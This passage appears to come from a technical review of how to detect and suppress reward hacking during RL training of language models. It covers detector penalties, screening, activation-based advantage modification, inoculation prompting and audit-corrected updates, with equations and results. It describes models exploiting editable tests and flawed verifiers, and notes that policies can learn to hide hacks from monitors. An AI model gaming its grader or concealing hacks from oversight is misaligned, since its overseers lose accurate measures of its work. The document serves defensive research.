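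- A language-model judge was right about half the time during training, although it caught 85 to 95% of hacks. The penalty still held hacking down, but two of the three screened runs turned to hacking. Both methods cost a good deal of honest performance.

Screening preserved about two percentage points more honest performance than the penalty when the detectors were equally accurate. Three runs are too few to rank the detectors, especially since most runs had either no hacking or large-scale hacking.

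A penalty can fail to deter hacking even with a 90% accurate detector. In these experiments, a pass earned 3, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average than failing honestly. To remove that advantage, the penalty must exceed the reward for passing divided by the share of hacks the detector catches, which is 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 here. A larger penalty also takes more reward from honest solutions that the detector flags by mistake.

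Screening can also fail when the detector discards most of the batch, because the few hacks it misses then make up a large part of what remains and the update reinforces them strongly. The share of rollouts discarded is therefore worth logging alongside the hack rate.

Training against a monitor can also teach a policy to conceal its hacks instead of giving them up.

### Adjusting the advantage

Wu and Tang built a detector that needs no examples of the hack. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects, with the sentences in each pair alike except that one involved taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations across 60 of these pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs. This direction also separated hacked coding rollouts from other coding rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51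 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

The paper's method, advantage modification, scores each rollout along this direction and standardises the scores within the group to give z. One version subtracts α·max(z, 0), with α = 2, from the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward, so pushing a score far below average adds no reward. The paper describes reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, but these are identical for all rollouts in a group, so a working implementation presumably reads them from the response.

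Because z compares rollouts within a group, the penalty weakens as hacking spreads. In Wu and Tang's setup, a successful hack earns 3.5 and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5, so the penalty has to exceed 3, which requires a z above 1.5. Suppose all hacks have one shortcut score and all other rollouts have another, and the penalty applies once per response. If hacks make up a share f of the group, then

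z = √((1 − f)/f),

which is above 1.5 only if f is below about 31%. By this calculation, the method is better suited to keeping a hack from taking over than to correcting a policy that already hacks most of the time. It fits a restart from an early checkpoint better than a continuation from the last one.

A second version multiplies the reward of above-average rollouts by 1 − α·sigmoid(z). With α at 2, that factor is negative for any z above zero. Even in a group with no hacks, an honest pass whose shortcut score is only slightly above average would lose all its reward. A smaller α would avoid this.

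Wu and Tang report that advantage modification suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generates text. Removing the direction restrains the model only while the intervention is in place, whereas modifying the advantage changes what the model learns. They measured the hack rate with the tests editable and honest performance with the tests locked. Other teams should do the same, because locking the tests for both measurements would hide any remaining tendency to hack, and leaving them editable for both would count hacks as solutions.

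### Changing the prompt

Forbidding hacks in the prompt was not enough in Hu and colleagues' runs. With inoculation prompting, developers instead tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable or even wanted, then remove that instruction when they use the model. They hope the model learns to hack when asked to, rather than as a general habit.

Inoculation gave Qwen3-4B only partial protection on the LeetCode problems with an editable test function. Some runs had low hack rates once the instruction was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that explicitly described the loophole protected best, but it also reduced honest performance the most. For repairing a run that has already started hacking, inoculation is a weaker choice than a penalty with a reasonably accurate detector.

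### When hacked and correct answers earn the same reward

Penalties and screening depend on a detector that can tell hacks from honest work. Moya and colleagues examine what happens when a verifier accepts some wrong answers and the training process has no information about which ones. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks (wrong but accepted) and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then

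proxy reward = p, and true reward = p(1 − q).

If the acceptance rate p rises from 60% to 62% while the hacked share of accepted outputs q rises from 20% to 25%, true reward, p(1 − q), falls from 48% to 46.5%. True reward falls whenever the loss from the higher hacked share exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

Two things determine whether the hacked share grows. One is its current size, because the more often the policy hacks, the more hacks contribute to the update. The other is whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Those changes can instead favour correct answers over hacks, so a hack present at the start doesn't always spread.

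In the simplest case, a single prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected response, and training adjusts a separate parameter for each. The hack then becomes more likely relative to the correct answer if it is already the more common of the two, and less likely otherwise. At first, both can become more common as the rejected response becomes rarer. Once the policy rarely gives the rejected response, the hack can become more common only if the correct answer becomes less common. This would produce the familiar rise and then fall in true reward, with no change in the verifier.

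Moya and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on starting conditions, in small simulations where the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, true reward rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. This is another reason to resume from a checkpoint where the hack is still rare.

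The proof that accepted errors cannot be detected from the training record also applies to remedies. No method that uses only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. If the correct answers and the hacks swapped places, the method would make the same adjustment and remove correct answers instead. This limit applies to KL penalties and gradient regularization, but they may still help when a team has good reason to think that hacks are less stable or less familiar than correct answers.

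### Correcting the update with audits

The missing information can come from audits, in which a trusted check establishes whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use these labels to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of a hack. Subtracting h from the update makes hacks less likely, but it can make correct answers less likely too, since both depend on the same parameters. They therefore first remove the part of h that would change the overall acceptance rate:

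correction = −λ · ( h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) · g ),

where g is the direction that most increases acceptance and λ sets the strength. For small steps, the correction leaves acceptance unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any fall in hacks that the correction causes comes with an equal rise in correct answers. The correction still has to be stronger than the pull of the flawed reward.

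To test the method, they trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except in the last pair, so copying the hint always passed. Fine-tuning first gave the model a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The model then trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five seeds on separate test prompts.

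| Method | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with the flawed verifier | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Subtracting h | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Full correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The full correction used an average of 72 audits per run when a quarter of accepted answers were audited, compared with 293 when all were. Its main advantage over simply subtracting h was speed. With full auditing, it reached 85% correct answers after five rounds, compared with 66% for the simpler method, which caught up by the end.

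A team that can audit every accepted answer already has a reliable reward and can train on it directly, so the results with partial audits are more useful. Moya and colleagues did not compare these results with those from scoring each audited hack as zero, which would be easier to add to an existing run.

### What limited audits cannot fix

The test favoured auditing because it had one obvious hack, which made up more than half of accepted answers from the start, and the audit labels were exact. A small number of audits may miss a rare hack. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks, 72 random audits have about an even chance of finding none.

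Random audits give an estimate of h that is correct on average, provided every accepted answer has some chance of being audited. To account for unaudited answers, each audited hack is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so it counts four times at an audit rate of 25% and a hundred times at 1%. At rates as low as 1%, the estimate varies widely from step to step, and a single correction may even increase hacking. If some kinds of answer can never be audited, for example because they take too long to check, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to account for hacks among them.

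Audits also have to continue as the policy changes, because a correction for the current hack may do little against the next one. In the simulations, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of responses instead of drawing new ones. Hacking stayed common when the set covered only a small fraction of the hacks, and fell only when coverage was broader.

A verifier that no longer accepts bad answers may still reject good ones. If it has both faults, repairing only the first can reduce hacks while the policy also loses correct answers that never earned reward, and true reward may fall overall. The guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts, so performance on some kinds of task can get worse while the average improves.

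The auditor's mistakes also limit how well the repair works. If an auditor marks a hack as correct, the correction does not counteract it, and the flawed verifier keeps rewarding it. Because the audit labels become part of training, the team needs a separate gold measure to judge whether the repair worked.
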